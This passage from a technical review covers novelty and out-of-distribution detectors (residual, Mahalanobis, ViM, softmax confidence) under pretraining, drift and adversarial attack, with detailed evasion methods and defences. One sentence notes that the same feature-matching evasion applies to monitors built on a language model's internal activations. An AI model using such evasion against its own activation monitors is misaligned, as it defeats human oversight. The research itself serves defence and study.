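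Pretraining data may include the supposedly novel classes. For example, Tiny ImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet, so the transformers in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests had probably been pretrained on some of the images treated as novel. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether this matters by comparing NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K with classes that don't, and found that pretraining did not help substantially more with the overlapping ones.

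A detector can miss even a familiar class. The pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions. A ViT trained to recognise the classes of ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of the same pictures as fur seals. Such a network therefore had the information needed to tell the animals apart, but the detector did not use it. The detector also accepted 84% of the donuts, which the classifier confused with bagels.

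Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried simple artificial images, such as a blocked or broken camera might produce. With the pretrained ViT, ViM accepted every plain white image and 46% of the grey ones, while softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance accepted none. ViM and both Mahalanobis distances did best on natural photographs, but each failed several of the artificial-image tests, which should be easy, on at least 21 of the 26 networks.

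### Pretraining and learning rates

Two pretrained transformers with the same architecture can differ greatly as detectors. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) tested 296 transformers that other researchers had trained with different data and settings. The best results on NINCO came from using Mahalanobis distance with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The lowest FPR95 was under 30%, while using the largest logit as the score gave about 45% to 60% with the same group of networks.

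Pretraining with CLIP gave a different result. When the models were fine-tuned on ImageNet, neither ViM nor Mahalanobis distance improved on scores computed from the logits, and their FPR95 was often above 90%. But ViM beat softmax confidence on three of the four CLIP transformers that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP organises its features differently because it learns by comparing the angles between vectors. More pretraining data therefore doesn't guarantee that a residual will work.

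A small change in fine-tuning can also make a detector much worse. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. Mahalanobis distance rejected nearly all the artificial images with most ViT-B/16 networks that were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned at a rate of 0.01. At a rate of 0.03, its FPR95 on those images was never below 30%. Some of the networks with which it failed had the highest classification accuracies in the study, so high accuracy on known images did not mean the detector would work. The largest logit detected the artificial images almost perfectly at both rates.

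Müller and Hein suspect that a low learning rate preserves a useful structure from pretraining. They recommend combining it with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) during pretraining. Fine-tuning was still necessary, because Mahalanobis distance always worked better after it. Someone who downloads a finished network can make only limited use of this advice, but can at least run the artificial images through the detector before relying on it.

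### Language models

The same methods apply to text classifiers as to image classifiers. A classifier that sorts customer messages by topic, for example, turns each message into a feature vector, so an engineer can fit a subspace to each topic or compute either Mahalanobis distance.

A general language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, rather than to each of a fixed list of topics. After "The capital of France is", one continuation is far more likely than the rest, but after "My favourite food is", many are reasonable, so the largest probability may be low even though the sentence is ordinary. Low confidence in the next token is therefore weaker evidence of novelty than low confidence in an image's class.

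A residual avoids this problem by using the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model computes the probabilities. The engineer has to decide what counts as known text, because the training data may cover almost every subject. For an assistant that reviews contracts, the known text could be a collection of contracts, with one subspace for each type of contract. Relative Mahalanobis distance could compare a passage's distance from the contracts with its distance from general text. A feature that makes the passage unusual in both collections, such as its length, would then largely cancel out.

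The way tokens are combined also matters. A transformer's hidden states already depend on the surrounding words, so pooling them may lose less of the word order than it did in the DIME tests. But pooling can still hide a short, strange passage in a long, ordinary document.

All four studies of pretrained networks above used images, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier limit their conclusions to image classification. The predicted class's subspace won 26 of their 32 comparisons, which is a reason to try the same method on text but not evidence that it works there. The learning-rate results are a further reason to test each fine-tuned language model separately.

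## Does the rejection hold when the known classes drift?

A novelty detector's threshold usually comes from a sample of known inputs, so its false-rejection rate holds only while new members of the known classes resemble that sample. A new spectrometer, season or camera can enlarge the residuals of genuine members and make the detector reject many inputs it should accept. Softmax confidence can also fail under drift, though not always on the same data. Residual scores suffered more than softmax confidence in several tests on ImageNet, but on brain scans softmax confidence missed even a change in scan type.

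### What a threshold promises

SIMCA's usual limits assume a distribution such as the chi-square, so a chemist with only thirty bottles of olive oil can aim for a false-rejection rate of 0.1%, though the true rate may be quite different. DIME's percentile rule assumes no distribution, but thirty bottles are far too few to estimate a rate of 0.1%.

Conformal calibration is a percentile rule with a correction for the size of the sample. If $n$ held-out known inputs have novelty scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, a new input with score $s$ gets the p-value

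$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The detector rejects the input if $p$ is at most the chosen rate, such as 5%. If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The chance of a false rejection is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution.

The correction matters for small samples but makes almost no difference with thousands of held-out inputs. With thirty held-out bottles, a plain 5% percentile rule rejects a new bottle if at most one of the thirty lies further away, so it rejects 2 in 31 genuine bottles, or 6.5%. The conformal rule rejects a bottle only if it lies further away than all thirty, so it rejects 3.2% of genuine bottles. With ten held-out bottles, the percentile rule rejects 9.1% of genuine bottles and the conformal rule never rejects anything, because its smallest possible p-value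 is 1/11.

The conformal guarantee is an average over possible held-out samples. With a 5% target, the true rate of any one detector typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points with 99 held-out inputs, and by about 0.7 points with 999.

None of these methods limits how many novel inputs the detector accepts. Suppose that a detector receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them novel. Its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, and its FPR95 is 36%, about the same as RecOE's on ImageNet:

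| | Total | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Novel | 100 | 64 | 36 |

Only 11% of the flagged inputs are novel, so someone checking them would find almost eight known inputs for every novel one. The detector still helps, because novel inputs make up 1% of all inputs but only 0.4% of those it accepts. If drift raised the false-rejection rate to 20%, the detector would flag 1,980 known inputs, and only about 3% of all flagged inputs would be novel.

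Having many class models creates another problem, because SIMCA accepts an input if any one of them does. If each of 1,000 models wrongly accepts a novel input with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the chance that at least one accepts it is

$$1-0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Keeping the combined chance of an error down to 5% would require an error probability of about 0.00005 for each model. Real class models overlap, so their errors are not independent and the combined chance is probably lower than 63%. But a detector with many classes still needs to be tested as a whole, because a low error rate for each model does not guarantee a low combined rate.

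### A new instrument

A small drift can make a SIMCA limit unreliable. In the three-variable class from earlier, the residual has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of two directions, and the 95% limit on the squared residual is 0.060. If a new instrument adds 0.2 to every reading of the second variable, the model rejects about 42% of genuine samples instead of 5%. Adding 0.2 to the first variable instead, along which the class varies widely, would not change the residual.

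*Miniaturized NIR Spectroscopy in Food Analysis and Quality Control* lists small differences between near-infrared (NIR) spectrometers, such as wavelength accuracy, detector response and the distance between the sample and the optics. It concludes that models, including those for food authentication, are generally valid only for spectra from the instrument that recorded their calibration data. *PLS Subspace-Based Calibration Transfer for Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Quantitative Analysis* adds that models also go out of date when the measuring environment or the material changes. In Vanden Branden and Hubert's fruit data, for example, a different illumination system split the spectra of one cultivar.

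Mahynski gives the more extreme example of a classifier trained on high-resolution photographs of cats and dogs being given a hand-drawn dog. The guide's main defence is to include representative examples of every kind of known sample in the training data, though Mahynski concedes this is not always possible.

### Shifted images

Zhang and colleagues test this with what they call full-spectrum detection. They add corrupted images (ImageNet-C), pictures in other styles (ImageNet-R) and newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) to the known test data, count all these shifted images as known, and leave the novel images unchanged. For most detectors, AUROC on near-OOD images fell by more than ten points.

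*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes full-spectrum results for both softmax confidence and ViM. The table compares them with the standard results from Zhang and colleagues:

| Novel images | Detector | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 60.8% |
| Near-OOD | ViM | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Far-OOD | Softmax confidence | 85.2% | 72.3% |
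| Far-OOD | ViM | 92.7% | 80.1% |

ViM lost more on near-OOD images and about the same on far-OOD ones. On SSB-hard, which contains 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, it scored 45.9%, compared with 56.7% for softmax confidence. ViM averaged slightly higher across all five novel datasets, 69.1% against 67.7%, but only because of the textures dataset. Without it, softmax confidence led by 67.3% to 63.1%.

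Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, instead measured how well detectors separate shifted known images from ordinary ones. Here a high AUROC means that the detector tends to flag the shifted images. Their ImageNet results include the plain residual:

| Images compared with ordinary ImageNet images | Plain residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes, newly collected | 49.8% | 57.3% |
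| Known classes, corrupted | 67.8% | 83.8% |
| Known classes, other styles | 65.5% | 88.0% |
| Near-OOD classes | 48.4% | 72.1% |
| Far-OOD classes | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Both scores respond more strongly to a corrupted or restyled picture of a known class than to an ordinary photograph of a similar but unknown class. A user who wants to find new classes would therefore get many false alarms whenever image quality or style changes.

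Gutbrod and colleagues also compared the plain residual with softmax confidence on medical images. One of their networks distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people. Another classifies cells on microscope slides, and a third identifies surgical instruments in video. The table again shows how well each score separates shifted known images from ordinary ones:

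| Change in the known data | Plain residual | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New brain scanner | 93.9% | 54.5% |
| Different type of MRI scan | 100.0% | 19.4% |
| Slides from a second scanner | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Slides from a third scanner | 62.7% | 55.0% |
| Smoke during surgery | 57.1% | 32.0% |

The 19.4% means the network was usually more confident about the wrong type of scan than about the type it was trained on. The residual flagged all of these scans. But it was about as sensitive to the new scanner as to strokes (95.4%) or tumours (94.7%), so a doctor can't tell from a large residual whether the scanner or the disease is new.

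The residual probably responds weakly to smoke because the network learned to encode little of it. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the network focused mainly on the instruments, and the smoke was often elsewhere in the picture.

Drift can also make a detector look better at finding new classes than it is. One method, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, separated slides from new scanners with AUROCs of 98.6% and 99.8%, but scored only 71.5% and 73.8% on two other tumour types recorded with the original equipment. When a novel class also comes from a new scanner, as often happens in medical benchmarks, much of the detector's success may be due to the scanner.

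### When novel inputs drift too

In practice, fog affects known and unknown vehicles alike. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, therefore applied the same 15 corruptions, at their highest severity, to both known and novel images. The table shows average AUROCs on clean and corrupted images:

| Known data and network | Softmax, clean | ViM, clean | Softmax, corrupted | ViM, corrupted |
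|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, RegNetY-16GF | 86.9% | 87.6% | 72.8% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | 75.3% | 75.6% | 61.6% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | 79.8% | 85.1% | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 84.3% | 66.3% | 63.4% | 45.8% |

On ImageNet, ViM was slightly better than softmax confidence before the corruption and far worse than guessing after it. It gave a random corrupted image of an unknown class a higher novelty score than one of a known class only 30% of the time. Mahalanobis distance did so 26.3% of the time, and normalising the features raised this to 62.0%, still below softmax confidence. Differences in feature length therefore seem to cause much of the reversal, as they did with clean images.

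The reversal can also go the other way. *SABRE* (2026), which describes a system for choosing among detectors, reports that confidence-based scores fell below chance on tissue images, while Mahalanobis distance still worked well. A good result on clean photographs is therefore a poor guide to which score will still work when conditions change.

### Apple leaves

Most of these image tests use artificial corruptions or deliberate changes of style. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, used photographs of apple leaves taken in orchards, which vary naturally in lighting, background, angle and the age of the leaf. The 15,675 photographs show healthy leaves and four diseases. Shah fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on them and tested six methods on photographs of cars, textures and flowers, with the energy method in two versions:

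| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Extra "novel" class, trained on example outliers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy, without retraining | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Energy, with fine-tuning on example outliers | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
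| WOODS, trained on an unlabelled mixture of known and novel images | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |

The study did not test a residual. Its closest measure was the distance from an image's features to those of its five nearest training images, which detected flowers with an AUROC of 81% in the original network. Shah compares this with 58% for softmax confidence, but the table gives 41.5%. The two softmax figures add up to almost 100%, so one of them may come from a reversed score.

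The study also provides little evidence about drift, even though it uses natural photographs. Shah divided them at random, so the training and test sets contain the same mixture of conditions. A test of drift would use photographs from one season or orchard for training and from another for testing. Shah considered SCONE, a method that learns to accept shifted members of known classes, but left it out because distorting the photographs any further made the leaves unrecognisable.

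### Should a detector reject a shifted input?

Zhang and colleagues want detectors to accept every shifted member of a known class. They argue that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and that rejecting it wastes the classifier's ability to cope with blur. Li and colleagues likewise think that many users would prefer a classifier that handles mild shifts to a detector that flags them. They point out that engineers design networks and training methods to ignore such changes, such as small movements of the object within the picture.

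*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that detectors should catch these shifts because the network's output may be unreliable. Gutbrod and colleagues add that hospitals often have too little training data to make a network robust to every scanner. They recommend measuring detection and generalisation separately instead of combining them in a full-spectrum test.

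*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates two goals, finding new classes and preventing wrong labels. For the first, every shifted input from a known class should count as known, but for the second, only those that the classifier labels correctly should, which is the rule Jaeger and colleagues prefer.

In the full-spectrum test, the ResNet-50 labelled 54.4% of the known images correctly, compared with 76.2% in the standard test. If a detector accepted all of these images, as the test requires, almost half of them would have wrong labels. For a biologist searching plankton pictures for new species, however, flagging a blurred picture of a common species is a false alarm even if the classifier mislabels it.

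These detectors are also unreliable as drift alarms. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested detectors that need no retraining on shifted versions of ImageNet. They were close to random on small shifts, and most had AUROCs of only 74% to 76% on larger ones.

### Recalibrating, refitting and retraining

The simplest remedy is to collect known inputs under the new conditions and set a new threshold. In the example with the drifting instrument, the limit on the squared residual would have to rise from 0.060 to 0.146 to accept 95% of genuine samples again. The new limit would also accept a foreign sample with a squared residual of 0.10, which the old limit would have rejected. A new threshold can't improve the ranking of inputs either, so it would not help ViM on the corrupted ImageNet images.

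Chemists often try to correct the measurement instead. *Investigation of Direct Model Transferability Using Miniature Near-Infrared Spectrometers* notes that building a new model for each instrument would take too much time and labour when a company uses many. Calibration transfer converts the new instrument's spectra so that the old model can use them. *Calibration Transfer Based on Affine Invariance for NIR without Transfer Standards* distinguishes methods that measure the same samples on both instruments from methods that need no shared samples. In the example, shared samples would reveal the offset of 0.2, and subtracting it would bring the false-rejection rate back to 5% without raising the limit.

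Refitting the subspace to samples from both instruments also makes the model accept the new readings, but the model can then miss real novelty. If the offset were 2 instead of 0.2, PCA would probably treat it as a principal component. An adulterant that changed the spectrum in the same direction would then leave no residual, and only the score distance could detect it. A robust fit could instead discard spectra from a rarely used instrument as outliers. The image comparisons above provide no evidence on refitting, because ViM and the plain residual were fitted to the original training images.

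More varied training data can make the features less sensitive to drift. Zhang and colleagues tried AugMix, which trains the network on random mixtures of distorted copies of each image. In the full-spectrum test, it raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5% and softmax confidence's near-OOD AUROC from 60.8% to 63.1%. SHE, which compares an input's features with the average for its predicted class, gained more, rising from 61.2% to 69.7%. Their published results for AugMix do not include a residual score. ViM did about as well as softmax confidence on Lee and colleagues' WideResNet, which was trained with AugMix, but that network also differed from the ImageNet one in size and training data.

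Large-scale pretraining may also help. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled images. With softmax confidence and the largest logit as scores, this classifier beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier in both standard and full-spectrum tests.

Another option is to change detectors when conditions change. *SABRE* estimates each detector's reliability and gives no weight to those that have reversed. It reached 81.9% on one set of tissue images, compared with 80.4% for the best single detector. On natural images, it stayed within about a percentage point of the best single detector.

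Lee and colleagues' own method, DART, follows the drift as it happens:

1. Split the first batch of inputs into likely known and likely novel ones by softmax confidence, and average the features of each group.
2. Score each input in the next batch by its distance to the "known" average relative to its distance to the "novel" one.
3. Split the batch by this score and move both averages slightly towards the new groups.
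4. Do this at several layers and average the scores. Every few batches, use softmax confidence to check whether the two averages have swapped places, and swap them back if so.

DART reached an average AUROC of 89.1% on the corrupted ImageNet images, 16 points above softmax confidence. But half the inputs in each batch were novel, so it had far more novel examples to learn from than most deployed systems would receive. Lee and colleagues report that it can still work when only 1% are novel, if its two averages are initialized well. When they mixed five novel datasets in the same batches, AUROC fell to 68.1%. DART also has no equivalent of the conformal guarantee, because its averages depend on its own estimates of which inputs are novel.

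## Does the rejection hold against adversarially chosen inputs?

Unlike a new camera or season, an attacker can search for the input changes that the detector handles worst. Neither softmax confidence nor feature distance performs well against such a search. Changes too small for most people to notice can make novel images score as more familiar than known ones. The most effective defences also make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

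Researchers usually limit how far the attacker may change each pixel. Image files store the brightness of each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 1/255 allows a change of one step and 8/255 allows eight. Attacks also differ in their aims:

| Starting input | Attacker's aim | What the attack must fool |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A wrong label | Classifier |
| Known | A wrong label that the detector accepts | Classifier and detector |
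| Novel | Acceptance as a known class | Detector |
| Known | Rejection as novel | Detector |

An adaptive attack is designed against both the classifier and the detector. An attack on the classifier alone is the easiest for a detector to withstand, because the attacker does not try to avoid detection. A novel input has no correct label to change, so the attacker only needs to get it accepted. An attacker may also try to sabotage the system by getting genuine inputs rejected, since a system that can be made to do this on demand is of little use.

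### Attacks on the classifier alone

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, altered known images to fool a classifier, then tested whether 16 detectors could tell them from ordinary images. The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Attack | Softmax confidence | Energy | ViM | Mahalanobis distance |
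|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.1% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 99.95% |
| PGD on one patch | 22.2% | 10.6% | 24.5% | 90.0% |
| FGSM | 70.5% | 74.4% | 71.3% | 52.9% |
| DeepFool | 60.8% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 49.2% |

PGD (projected gradient descent) alters the image in many small steps to increase the classifier's error, here keeping the change within 4/255. The patch version alters only one small square of the image but doesn't limit the size of the change, so it is visible. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) takes a single step, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

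An AUROC of 4.1% means that attacked images nearly always had higher confidence than ordinary ones. PGD keeps increasing the error after the label is already wrong, which pushes the logit of a wrong class far above the others and raises confidence above that of most real photographs. ViM includes a residual, but it also subtracts a term that grows with the logits. Since energy alone scored almost zero, very large logits probably outweighed the residual.

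Lorenz and colleagues attribute the success of Mahalanobis distance against PGD to its use of the covariance. The distance heavily weights directions in which the training features vary little, and PGD may cause large movements along them. A plain residual lacks these weights, so it might not do as well.

DeepFool was not designed to evade Mahalanobis distance, but on CIFAR-10 Mahalanobis distance detected it with an AUROC of 79.6%, compared with 86.9% for softmax confidence. DeepFool moves an image just across the boundary between two classes, which may hardly change the features. The two largest logits are then nearly equal, so the confidence can't be much above 50%, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 images usually get very high confidence. Softmax confidence detected DeepFool less well on ImageNet, possibly because many ordinary ImageNet photographs also get low confidence.

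A detector could reject images with suspiciously high confidence as well as low confidence. This would catch many of the PGD images, but an attacker who knew the rule could stop the attack when the confidence reached an ordinary level.

Lorenz and colleagues observe that detectors tend to do well on either attacked images or naturally novel ones, but rarely on both. Mahalanobis distance is an example, since without normalisation it did poorly on novel photographs in Shen and colleagues' ImageNet test.

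The question of whether a detector should reject blurred pictures of a known class also applies to attacked ones. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating attacked pictures of known classes as novel. By Jaeger and colleagues' rule, the detector should reject an attacked picture if the classifier gets its label wrong, which nearly always happened under PGD.

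### Novel images altered to look known

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked the detectors themselves. The known images came from CIFAR-100 and the novel ones from CIFAR-10, and the network was a large pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Fort altered 128 novel images by at most 1/255 per pixel, with a separate attack on each score:

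| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP, given the class names | 94.7% | Below 10% |

The CLIP detector was the easiest to fool, even though it compares an image with the names of the known and novel classes and so uses information that the other detectors lack.

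Relative Mahalanobis distance held up best, but Fort used the same arbitrarily chosen step size throughout, and a stronger attack might lower any of these results. The advantage was also smaller when the novel images were house numbers. In that test, AUROC fell from 99.4% to 34.5% for Mahalanobis distance and from 97.2% to 43.2% for the relative version.

An attacker who can only upload a small image may have much less power than one who can change the network's input directly. CIFAR images measure 32 × 32 pixels, and the system enlarges them to 384 × 384 before the network processes them. Fort's main attack altered the enlarged images, which have 144 times as many pixels. When Fort altered the small originals instead, Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of 93.1% and the relative version 90.1%.

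Averaging the scores of two transformers also improved detection under attack. Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 56.1% and 54.9% with the separate transformers and 68.7% with the averaged scores, even though the attack targeted the average. For relative Mahalanobis distance, averaging raised the AUROC from about 69% to 78.6%.

Neither Fort nor Lorenz and colleagues tested per-class residuals, so their results are only indirect evidence about a SIMCA-style detector.

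### The first PCA detectors

Several early detectors of adversarial images used PCA. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, including three of these. They considered attackers who know nothing about the detector, attackers who know its type and how it was trained but don't have the detector itself, and attackers who know everything about it. Attackers with full knowledge could evade all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

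Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the PCA detector closest to SIMCA. They ran PCA on the pixels and found that adversarial images had unusually large values in the low-variance components, which make up a residual. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on the MNIST handwritten digits and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always zero because the digits are centered in the frame. The last 74 of the 784 components mostly describe this border and hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. An ordinary attack changes the border slightly, which gives these components unusually large values.

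CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference there. Even on the digits, they could restrict an attack to the leading components and leave the others, which the residual measures, unchanged.

Another group had trained a classifier on only the leading components, leaving out the low-variance ones. With 25 components, an attack needed a change nearly three times as large as with all 784, but the classifier was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same reduction to images before giving them to a convolutional network, it did not make the network harder to fool.

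The third detector used PCA on a network's inner layers, followed by linear classifiers trained on attacked images. Its first stage had caught 80% of images from an older attack with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, it caught 62% of altered digits but also rejected 37% of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% of altered images and rejected 40% of ordinary ones.

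A fourth detector also measured how typical an image's features were, but it compared them with the features of training images from the predicted class instead of using PCA. On CIFAR-10, the altered image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time, again even though the attack did not try to evade the detector. On MNIST, the detector worked until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack against it. That attack had to change images almost twice as much on average as it would have without the detector, which was enough for people to start noticing the changes.

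Keeping such a detector secret may not help much. Carlini and Wagner fitted a detector to 95% of the MNIST training images and gave an attacker the other 5%. The attacker built a substitute detector from that 5%, and attacks designed against the substitute worked just as well on the real one. A SIMCA subspace is probably no harder to imitate, because PCA on two large samples of the same class should find similar leading directions.

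### Why the residual gives no protection by itself

A network's training software computes gradients, which show how a small change in any number affects the final error. An attacker can use the same software to find out how each pixel affects the residual. If $P=I-UU^\top$ removes the part of a vector inside the principal subspace, and $J$ is the matrix of the features' sensitivities to the pixels, the squared residual and its gradient are

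$$q(x)=\lVert P(h(x)-m)\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla q(x)=2J^\top P(h(x)-m)$$

No part of this formula is harder to compute than the gradient of the classifier's error, so an attacker can look for a change that alters the label and keeps the residual small. Making the gradient hard to compute may only delay the attack because, as Lorenz and colleagues note, attackers can approximate it.

An image also usually has far more pixel values than the network has features. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. If the features respond to the pixels in sufficiently different ways, an attacker can produce any small movement of the features, including one inside the principal subspace, with some small change to the pixels. This argument doesn't show how large the change must be to alter the label, but Fort's results suggest that it can be very small.

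Class models reduce the range of features an attacker can use to avoid rejection, but they don't eliminate it. In the earlier network with three features, class A centres on (3, 0, 0) and class B on (0, 3, 0). Suppose an attacker alters an image of class A until its features are exactly (0, 3, 0). Its residual from B's subspace and its score distance are both zero, and its softmax confidence matches that of a typical member of B. No detector based only on these features could distinguish it from a real member of B with the same features. The same problem affects monitors that rely on a language model's internal activations.

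SIMCA may be harder to attack in a chemistry laboratory. A dishonest oil producer can't adjust the reading at each of 500 wavelengths the way an attacker can adjust pixels. But a producer with access to a similar spectrometer could try many adulterants and sell the oil that passes. None of the attack studies tested this.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting an altered image might seem easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is limited. Suppose that a classifier with a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for some known image. This means that it labels the original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance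 $\epsilon/2$:

1. Take an altered image within $\epsilon/2$ of the original. If the detector accepts it, use the label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, so its label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

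The search would take far too long for this classifier to be usable in practice, but it is useful for checking published results. If a detector's reported robustness implies a classifier much better than any known, the test probably used attacks that were too weak. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed.

In Tramèr's analysis, the CIFAR-10 results for the Mahalanobis detector that Lee and colleagues published in 2018 implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy against perturbations of 10/255, while the best known classifier reached 59%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's PCA detector implied at least 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, compared with 30%. Tramèr's main explanation for these gaps is that most of the detector papers he examined tested only fixed attacks and assumed that the detector would stop others.

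The proof does not rule out robust detection, or a very slow classifier that is much more robust than current ones. Tramèr doubts that such a classifier is possible, because robustness seems to be limited more by the amount of training data than by computing power. The proof also covers only altered versions of known images, so it does not directly apply to novel images altered to look known.

### Training on attacked images

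The most direct defence is to include attacked images in training. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) does this with both known images and example outliers. It extends outlier exposure with a penalty for large changes in the output when an attack alters an image of either kind. In a small two-dimensional test, training against attacks on one kind gave no protection against attacks on the other.

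The table shows their results with a ResNet-18 and a limit of 8/255. The AUROCs are averages over several novel datasets:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC without an attack | 92.0% | 77.2% |
| Known images altered to look novel | 77.6% | 52.0% |
| Novel images altered to look known | 80.2% | 52.0% |
| Both altered | 60.4% | 30.1% |
| Classification accuracy without an attack | 84.2% | 60.5% |

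HALO performs much better under attack than undefended detectors. With CIFAR-100 images as the novel data for a CIFAR-10 network, an attacker who altered the novel images reduced the score of ordinary outlier exposure from 90.6% to 0.2%, and that of HALO from 83.4% to 67.5%. Attacks made using another network did less damage than direct ones, which suggests that HALO's robustness doesn't come only from hiding its gradients.

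Robust training seems to lower accuracy by 11 to 17 points. Lorenz and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 networks reached 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on CIFAR-100, although the two groups trained their networks differently. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, HALO was also little better than guessing once an attacker altered either the known or the unknown images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues list this failure on harder datasets as the main limitation of current methods, including their own.

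Robust training also changed which score worked best. When the attacker altered the novel images, AUROC on the CIFAR-10 network was 74.4% for relative Mahalanobis distance, 78.5% for softmax confidence and 80.0% for generalised entropy. Fort had found relative Mahalanobis distance much more robust than softmax confidence. HALO trains the softmax output directly, which may explain the difference.

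*RODEO* (2025) generates training outliers adapted to the known data and reports much better results than earlier methods under strong attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* aims to resist attacks on both known and novel images without a large collection of outliers.

### Adding noise and proving limits

Adding random noise to images can make an existing detector more robust without retraining the network. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, which scores 25 noisy copies of each image and takes the median. If the median looks typical of known images, ROSS adds a bonus for scores that vary little among the copies. Each image requires 25 passes through the network instead of one.

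With CIFAR-10 as the known data, altering novel images by up to 8/255 lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence to 3.8%. ROSS raised it to 52.7%, which is still close to guessing. At 2/255, ROSS raised AUROC from 57.8% to 77.7%. More noise gave better protection but worse results on unaltered images. The attack was not fully adaptive because it targeted the original score rather than the median and bonus. An attacker who took the noise into account might lower AUROC further.

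Certified methods avoid this uncertainty by proving that no attack within a given limit can succeed. Randomized smoothing, for example, labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. A small change to the input only slightly changes the probability of each noisy copy, so it can't overturn a large enough majority. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as the strongest certification method, with running time as its main weakness. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends certification to standard novelty detectors and adds a model that removes noise from the images.

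*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) certified an AUROC of at least 98.2% for detecting defects in wire grids, one of the MVTec categories. The guarantee covers changes to the image with an L2 norm of up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image would alter each value by only about 0.13/255. Covering larger changes requires more noise, which can hide the defects.

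*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) measures how far an input's features are from those of the nearest training example. It can guarantee that the test detects an adversarial input only if the alteration exceeds a minimum size, so the guarantee might not cover the very small changes that DeepFool makes.

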